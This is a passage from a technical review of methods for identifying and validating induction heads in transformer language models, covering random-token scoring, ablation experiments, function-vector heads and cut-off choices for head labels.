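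Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that match length affects the induction scores of L5H1 and L5H5 in GPT-2 small differently. They built random sequences in which they controlled how many tokens matched before the continuation. L5H1's score was below 0.3 when only one token matched and rose sharply to more than 0.7 when two or more did. L5H5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token.

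When a 50-token block is repeated once, the first token of the second copy has a one-token match, and every later token has a longer one. A head that scored 0.25 on one-token matches and 0.75 on longer ones would average (0.25 + 49 × 0.75) / 50 = 0.74, so its weakness on one-token matches would not show. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that L5H1 has the highest prefix-matching score in GPT-2 small. L5H5 would probably rank well above L5H1 on a test that repeats only one token, such as Hoogland and colleagues' test.

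Kissane and colleagues then tested whether the difference held on real text. They collected passages from the training distribution where at least two tokens matched, and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, leaving only a single-token match. The average induction score of L5H1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43. The difference found on random tokens therefore carried over to ordinary text, at least for these two heads in one small model.

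Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads make a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens, which need not all be identical. A repeated block of random tokens can't show how much mismatch such a head tolerates, because every preceding token matches exactly. Replacing a few tokens in the second copy with other random tokens would test this and keep the advantages of random input.

### Heads that pass and also do other work

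Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that all pass the random-token test but do very different things on meaningful text.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | Behaviour on meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names, phrases and whole sentences |
| Translation head | 0.85 | 0.20 | Matches words across English, French and German |
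| Pattern-matching head | 0.94 | 0.69 | Finds earlier lines of the same category |

Of the three heads, the one that only repeats text has the lowest prefix-matching score, and the one with the most abstract behaviour has the highest, so a high score doesn't mean that a head only does literal copying. The prefix-matching scores are above 0.5, so Olsson and colleagues can't have taken the plain average that their description suggests.

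The third head was tested on generated lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. A head that matched only the current token could not tell which earlier lines were relevant, because every line has a colon before the number. On a range of similar problems, the third head gave about 65% of its attention from the colons to the right positions. With four equally common categories, spreading attention evenly over the earlier numbers would give about 25%. The head often ignored lines that shared one word but belonged to a different category.

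The copying score can also mislead. The translation head, for example, didn't always raise the matching word's logit directly, even when it attended to the right place. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output further.

They offer two explanations for why one head does both literal copying and more abstract matching. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general rule, as repeating an English sentence is a special case of translating it. Alternatively, the head may copy literally when it reads the tokens themselves, and match more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed about them. If the second explanation is right, the result on random tokens measures only one of several input paths. However, all three examples come from heads that had passed the test, so they can't show how many abstract heads fail it.

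Other heads have roles with no obvious connection to each other. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. These are separate networks that approximate each output as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. The researchers inspected the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

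This estimate is rough because it depends on human judgement and on features that imperfectly reproduce the original outputs. The researchers also linked features to heads using the autoencoder's weights, which don't show how often a head uses each feature.

They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. L10H2 seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also to predict the strings of characters at the end of web addresses. In both tasks, ablating it affected the model's loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. A test made only of repeats could detect the digit copying but not the web address prediction.

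In the name-predicting task, *Interpretability in the Wild* found that two induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, help to convey the position of the repeated name, but it did not establish how the model represents this position. Kissane and colleagues found that this representation depends largely on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and", as in "John and Mary".

One experiment replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. These sentences had different names and extra text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where zero ablation of the same outputs counts as 0%. When the other sentences differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%. The experiment replaced the output of every head in these layers, so it doesn't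 isolate the induction heads. But it does show that the word "and" matters, which no sequence of random tokens could have shown.

### How details of the input change the score

Omitting the start token can change whether a head passes, even in a sequence of a hundred or more tokens. Olsson and colleagues, who left it out of their copying test by mistake, don't explain why some heads score anomalously low without it, but the reason may be how much attention goes to the first position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured attention to each model's 1,000 most frequent tokens. These tokens fill about two thirds of the positions in ordinary web text but receive only 18% to 42% of the attention, almost entirely because so much goes to the first position. Without a start token, the first random token becomes the default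 target for attention, although it is also part of the pattern that the head should match. GPT-2 has no dedicated start token, so researchers usually use its end-of-text marker instead.

Block length affects both the score and its baseline. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses two copies of a 50-token block, the default in the software library TransformerLens, but shortens the block to half the context when both copies don't fit. A model with a 16-token context gets a block of 8. The head from the earlier example, with scores of 0.25 and 0.75, would then score 0.69 instead of 0.74, because single-token matches make up an eighth of the test. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.08 instead of 0.014. Part of any difference between models with short and long contexts therefore comes from the test.

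Extra copies make single-token matches rarer. In four copies of 25 tokens, only one of the 75 repeated tokens lacks a longer match. A head that attends more strongly once a text has repeated several times would also score higher with four copies than with two. Reporting the score for each copy separately would show this without extra model runs.

Random-token tests also differ in which tokens they use. Olsson and colleagues leave out the most and least common ones, whereas *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) draws uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Very common tokens, such as commas, may attract attention for reasons unrelated to repetition, and a model may have seen very rare tokens too seldom to represent them well. If a rule excludes the top and bottom 4% of the vocabulary by frequency, a uniform draw of 50 tokens contains about four that the rule would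 have removed. This may make little difference to a strong induction head but could matter for heads near a threshold.

Accidental repeats within a block are another risk. A block of 1,000 tokens drawn with replacement from 50,000 will contain about ten identical pairs, and each pair creates a second match with a different continuation. Drawing without replacement avoids this.

The number of sequences also varies between papers. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) averages over 4 random seeds, and *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* averages over 40 sequences. Using more sequences reduces random variation but does not remove errors that all the sequences share.

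### The same heads on text and speech

Changing the kind of token is a stricter check than changing the block length. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* with SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers trained further on a mixture of text and speech. SpiritLM reads speech as tokens that each represent 25 milliseconds of sound.

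Pouw and colleagues repeated blocks of 50 different random tokens four times and averaged the scores over 25 sequences. The blocks contained only text tokens, only speech tokens, or 25 of each in random order. They left out the most common 4% and the rarest 4% of tokens. The scores had a similar distribution across heads for all three inputs, but their strength varied. Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM, which may mean that SpiritLM's extra training on speech weakened induction, though Pouw and colleagues say this needs further work.

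They also scored the heads on prompts that asked the model to turn written sentences into speech. For each token that had occurred before, they measured attention to the token after its earlier occurrence and compared this with attention to a randomly chosen earlier token, scoring text and speech separately. The 50 highest-scoring heads for text and the 50 for speech had 25 heads in common.

SpiritLM's top 50 heads for text and top 50 for speech have 25 in common. The model has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated lists of 50 would share only two or three. This is strong evidence that many heads match prefixes in both text and speech. But a researcher who scored the model only on text would miss half of the top speech heads. Zeroing just those 25 speech-specific heads damaged performance about as much as zeroing all 50 top speech heads, while zeroing the 25 text-specific heads did less harm.

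*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* uses a different safeguard, which directly tests whether heads selected on one kind of input matter on another. It selects heads with random text tokens, then stops those heads from attending to the speech in a real recording and measures how many more transcription errors the model makes. For comparison, it does the same to an equal number of other heads from the same layers.

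### Scoring heads on real repeats

A version of the prefix-matching score for natural text has to find repeats that occur by themselves, and then separate the effect of the repeat from everything else that makes a continuation likely. The work of Pouw and Kissane suggests a procedure along these lines:

1. Find each position i whose token occurred earlier, at position j. Leave out cases where j = i − 1, as in "very very", because the token after the earlier occurrence is then the current token itself.
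2. Record how many preceding tokens also match, and whether the text really continues as it did before.
3. Estimate how predictable the continuation is without the repeat, by replacing the earlier passage and reading off the model's probability for the next token. Group the cases by this probability.
4. Replace only the earlier matching token at j with a random one, and measure how much attention to position j + 1 falls.

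With A′ for the attention weights after the replacement in step 4, the score for each group is

natural-text score = average of A(i, j + 1) − A′(i, j + 1)

In the "Harry Potter" example, a true induction head might give "Potter" 0.60 of its attention normally and 0.05 after a random token replaces the first "Harry", for a score of 0.55. A head that attends to surnames might drop from 0.60 to 0.52, for a score of only 0.08. If a head scores well only where the continuation was already predictable, it probably relies on more than the repeat.

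Pouw and colleagues' comparison with a random earlier token corrects for heads that spread their attention widely, but not for heads that prefer plausible continuations. Their prompts are also a narrow sample of natural text. In the basic condition, they chose example sentences that share no words with the target sentence, so many of the repeats in the text must come from the labels and stop markers that structure the prompt, or from words such as "the".

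In natural text, a repeated token is often followed by a different token than before. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature in a small two-layer model that activates when induction predicts "board" as the next token. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the induction pattern was present but the feature stayed inactive. "Board" was clearly the wrong prediction in all of them, often because a stronger match pointed to another token. Two copies of a random block contain no such conflicts, so they don't show how a head behaves when matches compete.

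The last step is to compare how heads rank on random and natural text. Spearman's rank correlation can be high even when the two rankings disagree about the top heads. If a model has 1,000 heads and the rankings agree except that the top head on random tokens comes last on natural text, the correlation is still 0.994. For researchers who only want to select a few heads, the overlap between the two lists of top heads is a better measure. Scoring two halves of the natural text separately shows how much the lists would differ from noise alone.

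Pouw and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They report, and their plots show, that scores from random sequences and from their prompts are distributed similarly across heads. But they don't give a rank correlation or say how much the top heads under the two methods overlap.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* suggests another way to compare heads that doesn't need a target position. The method predicts each head's output from the tokens present in a text and the head's average behaviour towards them, then measures how much the real output differs from this prediction. In GPT-2, the difference grows when a text starts to repeat, and it grows most in L5H1, which also ranks first on prefix matching.

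## Whether high-scoring heads matter to the model's behaviour

Researchers use ablation to find out whether a model depends on its high-scoring heads. The answer varies with the behaviour they measure, and for induction heads they have mostly measured three:

- Repetition: how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens when the block appears a second time.
- Few-shot tasks: how often the model answers correctly after a prompt with a few worked examples.
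- Loss on ordinary text, either overall or as the drop in loss between early and late tokens.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot performance, so *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) proposes calling the older measure the token-loss difference.

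Heads can matter for one of these behaviours and hardly affect another. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores in GPT-2 small. This removed 60.8% of the model's gain from repetition but raised its loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats, which reduces the typical probability of the correct next token to about 91% of its previous value.

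### Ablating the top five heads

Wang gave each model a start token, a block of 128 random tokens and an exact copy of that block. The copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. For GPT-2 small, the gain is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats. Mean-ablating the top five heads reduces it to 12.51 − 7.65 = 4.86 nats, a 60.8% reduction.

These percentages are easy to misread because loss is logarithmic. A loss of 0.21 nats corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 81% for the correct token, and a loss of 7.65 nats to about 1 in 2,100. GPT-2 small therefore keeps 39% of its gain while losing most of its ability to copy. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the top five heads removes only 4.7% of the gain, but the typical probability of the correct token falls from 82% to 54%.

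Wang also ablated a larger group in each model, selected mainly from the weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, the method computes how far the later head reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier head's output-value matrix, R is one of the matrices through which the later head reads the residual stream, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. C is zero if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. The method links pairs of heads whose C is unusually high for their type of connection and distance in layers, and a clustering algorithm then divides the linked heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five top induction heads. Ablating the whole community removed 94.7% of the copying gain.

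The table gives the share of the copying gain that each ablation removed. Both control columns report the median of five random sets, each the same size as the community.

| Model | Top five heads | Whole community | Community size | Control from the same layers | Control from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 30 of 144 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 47 of 384 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
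| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 184 of 720 | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 32 of 144 | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% | 25 of 144 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 443 of 1,024 | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results are clearest in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, where ablating random heads had little effect. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of all heads, and ablating it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests that much of the damage was general. In GPT-Neo, random ablations were almost as harmful as the targeted one, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. Pythia-160m copies poorly even when intact, typically giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,500.

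In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. A control set from the same layers therefore had to include 222 of the community's heads, which explains why removing it destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Removing 443 heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, so the number of ablated heads can't explain the damage. But the community contains 43% of the model's heads, so it doesn't narrow down where copying happens.

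Wang interprets the small effects of ablating five heads in GPT-2 medium and large as a sign that other heads compensate. Part of the difference may arise because five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. But in Pythia-2.8B, ablating the top five heads destroyed 41.3% of the gain, even though they are just 0.5% of the total. Something other than size seems to make copying depend more on the highest-scoring heads in some models than in others.

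### Why removing one head may change nothing

Wang also ablated parts of GPT-2 small's community separately. Removing the previous-token head L4H11 destroyed 1.9% of the copying gain, and removing the 24 other community heads outside the top five destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, almost five times the sum of the separate effects. Some of the 24 probably do the same job as L4H11, so the model keeps most of the copying gain when it loses either L4H11 or its substitutes, but not when it loses both.

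The effects of ablating groups of heads separately can also add up to more than the effect of ablating them together. Ablating the top five heads destroys 60.8% and ablating the other 25 destroys 72.9%, a total of 133.7%, but ablating all 30 together destroys only 94.7%. We would expect this if the heads work in sequence. Induction needs a previous-token head and then an induction head, so removing either stage breaks the same process, and both measurements count that loss.

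Two working heads can both look useless. Suppose the correct token has one rival, and without any induction head its logit is 3 lower than the rival's. Heads A and B both attend to the match and copy it. If they are independent, each adds 4 to the correct token's logit regardless of what the other does. If B is a backup, it adds 4 only when A's contribution is missing.

| Heads ablated | Lead over the rival, independent heads | Probability of correct token | Lead over the rival, B as backup | Probability of correct token |
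|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99% | 1 | 73% |
| A | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| B | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| A and B | −3 | 5% | −3 | 5% |

If head B is a backup for head A, ablating either one alone leaves the probability of the correct token at 73%, but ablating both lowers it to 5%. If the two heads contribute independently, ablating either one lowers the probability from 99% to 73%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this drop, because the correct token stays ahead of its rival until both heads are ablated.

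The backup case is an example of self-repair, in which later components respond to an ablation and make up for part of it. Self-repair can also happen without a spare copying head. Suppose a name-mover head raises a name's logit by 3, and a copy-suppression head such as L10H7 then lowers it by half that amount, leaving a net increase of 1.5. Ablating the name mover removes the increase of 3 but also leaves the copy-suppression head with nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by only 1.5, half of the name mover's direct effect. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name-predicting task to this mechanism.

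A correctly labelled head can therefore have a small ablation effect. "Induction head" describes what a head does, and the model may not need that head because others do the same thing. But a small effect doesn't support the label either, since ablating a head that does nothing would also change nothing. Telling these cases apart requires ablating heads together, and there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776. In practice, researchers ablate groups of high-scoring heads, which shows whether the group matters but not what each head contributes.

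### Restoring one head at a time

Redundancy is less of a problem for a researcher who restores a head instead of removing it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* does this with a token-copying score, computed in four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, in which a sequence of random tokens appears once in full and then again up to the point where one more token is due.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which other random tokens replace the whole first copy, so nothing repeats.
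3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output at the last position with its output from the clean run.
4. Record how much the probability of the token that would complete the repetition rises, and average this over 1,024 sequences.

In the two-head example, restoring A in a corrupted prompt would raise the correct token's lead from −3 to 1, although ablating A does nothing. Restoring B would have no effect if B is a backup, because B was inactive in the clean run. The procedure also doesn't measure what previous-token heads contribute at earlier positions, because it restores outputs only at the last position.

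A second score, the concept-copying score, is meant to identify heads that copy whole words. The word "waxwing", for example, may consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before "waxwing" is repeated, a head that copies single tokens should promote "w", while a head that copies the whole word should also help the model predict "ax" after it has received "w". The score measures this increase in the probability of the second token. For comparison, the researchers tested whether any head promoted the second of two random tokens in the same way. Some did, but in all four of the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models they studied, the largest effect was at most a third as large as for real words and names.

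These causal scores agree only partly with attention scores. Across heads in Llama-2-7B, the token-copying score correlated at 0.63 with value-weighted attention to the next token (the paper's version of the prefix-matching score), and the concept-copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. Attention accounts for about 40% of the variation between heads in token copying and about 19% in concept copying. A researcher who selected heads by attention alone would find many of the heads that promote the right token, but would rank them quite differently from the causal scores.

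The researchers then mean-ablated the heads that ranked highest on each score. The model read a list of ten words and had to complete a parallel list, for example of English translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but left translation and the other meaning-based tasks largely intact. Ablating the concept-copying heads had the opposite effect. Neither ablation did much harm to the copying of English words, presumably because either group can do it, so both groups would have looked unimportant if the model had been tested only on English words.

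With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a Python loop, wrote a more compact expression that did the same thing. Ablating the token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token-copying heads may also help with meaning-based tasks.

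### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues tested whether induction heads help a model recall a list in its original order. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to produce the copy of the tenth. The table gives the probability that the model recalled the next letter in the list immediately after recalling the one before it.

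| Model | Intact | 50 top induction heads ablated | 50 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

High-scoring heads clearly matter more than random ones at this number of ablations, but the pattern doesn't always hold. With 25 heads ablated, base Llama did slightly worse after random ablation (0.46) than after induction-head ablation (0.54). With 100 heads ablated, Qwen-Instruct scored 0.00 after random ablation and 0.25 after induction-head ablation. The results also varied widely between prompts. Bajaj and colleagues drew the random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score but didn't match them by layer, so some of the difference may come from which layers the heads are in.

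A harder experiment gave the models 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle. Over 5,000 orderings, intact Gemma-2-9b gave an average probability of 0.071 to the word that had followed the repeated word the first time, far above the 0.002 expected from an even guess among the 500 words. Ablating the top 100 induction heads reduced this to 0.002, but ablating 100 random heads also reduced it, to 0.005. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 0.001, so ablating its induction heads could barely lower the probability. Ablating 100 random heads in Llama raised it to 0.009, which suggests that some of these heads normally work against induction.

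The low starting values are less surprising given that only one token repeats. Kissane and colleagues had found that head L5H1 in GPT-2 small responds weakly to a single matching token, and similar heads would contribute little here. When the models copied lists of letters, by contrast, each new letter extended the match.

### Large losses on few-shot tasks

Two teams reached conflicting conclusions about induction heads in few-shot tasks. Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B). They replaced each head's output with its average over ordinary English text and compared the results with ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

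Most of the tasks used arbitrary labels, so the model had to learn the rule from the examples. One task labelled letter strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and strings without that pattern as "Bar". Another gave a label to each combination of word categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ablating 1% of heads or blocking the induction pattern in the same heads.

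| Model and task | Intact | Top heads ablated | Pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
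| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

On repeated letters, ablating about ten heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy most of the way to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The small loss on word pairs with two labels may be a ceiling effect like the one in the two-head example, where accuracy stays the same until the lead is gone. With only five examples, the same ablation lowered accuracy by 11 points instead of 3. With ten examples, ablating 3% of heads lowered it by 30 points.

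Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven standard language tasks. For each, they measured the benefit from examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, ablating the highest-scoring 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads removed 63.8% of this benefit, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film-review sentiment it removed 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them when those heads were ablated. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where the top heads mattered no more than random ones.

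Crosbie and Shutova also blocked only the induction pattern, so that, for example, the colon before an answer could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. This hurt performance nearly as much as ablating the same heads in Llama-3-8B, and usually more in InternLM2-20B. One possible reason is that attention weights must still sum to 1, so a blocked head attends to other tokens and may write something misleading, while a mean-ablated head writes a harmless constant.

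### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt argue that few-shot performance depends mainly on other heads, called function-vector heads. Their outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding the average outputs of several of these heads to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

Suppose the task is to give antonyms, and a prompt contains "hot: cold", "tall: short" and then "early:". The correct answer is "late". Shuffling the answers in the examples gives "hot: short" and "tall: cold", which no longer demonstrate the task. To score a head, the researcher replaces its output on the shuffled prompt with its average output on correct antonym prompts:

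function-vector score = (probability of "late" with the replacement) − (probability of "late" without it)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, the score is 0.10. The real scores average over many tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find function-vector heads and 19 others to measure the effect of ablation. Ablating the top function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating the top induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size. Ablating induction heads still did more harm than ablating random heads.

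They suspected that this remaining harm came from heads with high scores on both measures. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. But in most models, the top function-vector heads averaged around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. In a second experiment, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

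On ordinary text, by contrast, ablating induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning used this measure, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that few-shot accuracy depends more on other heads.

### How both few-shot results could be right

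Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of metric can't explain their results, but overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads could. Suppose ablating the ten heads with the highest induction scores lowers accuracy by 30 points, and two of the ten are also function-vector heads that account for 25 of those points. A researcher who spares those two and ablates the next two in the ranking instead might see a loss of only 5 points, close to the effect of ablating random heads. Both measurements would be correct, but only the second separates the effect of induction heads from that of heads that also encode the task.

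The reported percentiles make this explanation less certain. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 90th to 95th percentile corresponds to a rank between about 51 and 102, so a typical function-vector head would not be among the ten that Crosbie and Shutova ablated in Llama-3-8B. Some function-vector heads rank higher, and one or two strong ones could be enough. But neither Llama-3-8B nor InternLM2-20B was among the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Computing function-vector scores for the ablated heads in those two models would show whether overlap is the cause.

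The tasks also differ in whether the answer appears in the prompt, which could matter more. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label usually appears there several times, so a head can produce the answer by attending to the right label and copying it. Yin and Steinhardt describe the correct output as absent from the prompt. Wherever that is true, as with "late" in the antonym example, no head can copy the answer. Induction heads could therefore matter for choosing among labels in the prompt but not for producing answers that are absent from it.

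Blocking the induction pattern doesn't rule out function vectors either. A head that encodes the task may also need to attend to the labels after earlier colons, which the block would prevent. A drop in performance under the block therefore shows that the selected heads use these labels, but not whether they copy one or encode the task.

The comparison by Yin and Steinhardt has a different weakness. They select function-vector heads by their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Causal selection should do better on other few-shot tasks even if both mechanisms were equally important. Testing on separate tasks prevents the result from being circular, but doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would select induction heads by a causal score too, such as the token-copying score.

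Leaving the shared heads intact also can't show which of their functions matters. If a head both copies and encodes the task, ablating only the other induction heads shows that the model can do without those heads, but not that it can do without the shared head's copying.

Training checkpoints suggest why some heads score well on both measures. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Several heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may have kept their induction function and added others, which would lower their measured induction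 scores. However, they point out that ablating function-vector heads without high induction scores does substantial harm, which counts against this second explanation.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports a similar change in OLMo-2-7B, where some concept-copying heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. A label based on a head's score at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong at a later one.

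### Changing the training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the importance of induction heads without ablating any. They looked for the training examples that help these heads form, then trained models with fewer or more of those examples.

Chen and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would change a property of the trained model. The calculation compares the direction in which the example pushes the parameters with the direction that would change the property, and corrects for the curvature of the training loss. They restricted it to the parameters of one head and used a measure of that head's induction behaviour as the property. The most influential examples were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters.

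They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period in which induction heads normally form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the rise in prefix-matching scores, and duplicating them made the scores rise sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had no comparable effect. The token-loss difference changed in the same direction as the prefix-matching scores. Adding influential examples had almost no lasting effect on overall loss or factual recall.

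This avoids the unnatural internal states that ablation can cause, but it is less specific. Repetitive text may teach a model other ways of using context, and those could improve the token-loss difference without induction heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. Examples selected for one induction head also affected the others, so the experiment can't measure how much any single head matters.

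The experiment measured the token-loss difference, so it doesn't settle the disagreement over few-shot tasks either. The retraining also covered an early part of training, when induction heads were forming. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, function-vector heads emerged thousands of steps later.

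## How to validate a head label

To validate a label such as "induction head", a researcher has to set the minimum score for the label, ablate that head alone to measure its effect, and test whether the proposed mechanism produces that effect. All three steps are needed because a head can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Where to set the cut-off

The simplest way to turn scores into labels is to use a fixed cut-off, such as a prefix-matching score of 0.3, which about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B reach. For their ablations, Crosbie and Shutova instead took the top 1% and top 3% of heads ranked by score. In Llama-3-8B, the top 3% happens to end near a score of 0.3. In InternLM2-20B, the top 3% is 69 heads, whatever the 69th head's score is.

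One advantage of a fixed cut-off is that it can select nothing. Suppose a researcher applies each rule to Llama-3-8B and to an untrained copy with random weights, whose heads spread their attention almost evenly:

| Rule | Heads selected in the trained model | Heads selected in the untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.3 or more | About 31 | 0 |
| Top 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Top 5% (95th percentile) | 51 | 51 |

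A percentile cut-off selects the same number of heads from any model of this size, even one that can't perform induction. But a fixed cut-off doesn't transfer between scoring methods, because a perfect head scores 1 under some methods and 0.5 under others.

Lists of fixed length are also less selective in small models. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) label a head in GPT-2 small as a previous-token or induction head if it ranks in the top ten for that type and has no other label yet. Ten heads are 7% of GPT-2 small but only 1% of Llama-3-8B. *Interpretability in the Wild* had named L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads, but in their replication Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had the highest score.

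### Percentiles on two scores

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, which requires a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying, measures copying with a z-score. It takes the head's direct effect on the correct next token in the second copy of a random block and compares this with the head's effects on 512 random tokens that don't occur in the sequence:

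z = (effect on the correct token − average effect on the 512 tokens) / standard deviation of the 512 effects

If the head raises the correct token's logit by 1.2, and the other 512 effects average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, then z = 4. A head that does nothing relevant scores about 0 and one that suppresses the correct token scores below 0, a distinction the copying evaluator can't make because of its ReLU. Like the evaluator, the score doesn't measure the size of the head's output.

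None of the 512 comparison tokens occurs in the sequence, so a head that copies every token in the sequence equally would also get a high z. Because such a head doesn't concentrate its attention on the match, the prefix-matching criterion should exclude it here. A researcher who used the copying score alone would do better to compare the correct token with other tokens from the same sequence.

Seven heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed both criteria. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since seven or more would pass only about 1% of the time if the two scores were unrelated. But the number depends on the percentile used as the cut-off, so it isn't a count of the model's induction heads. None of the ten "opinion heads" passed. All ten also have copying scores close to 0, which is better evidence because it would hold at any reasonable cut-off.

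### What a null distribution adds

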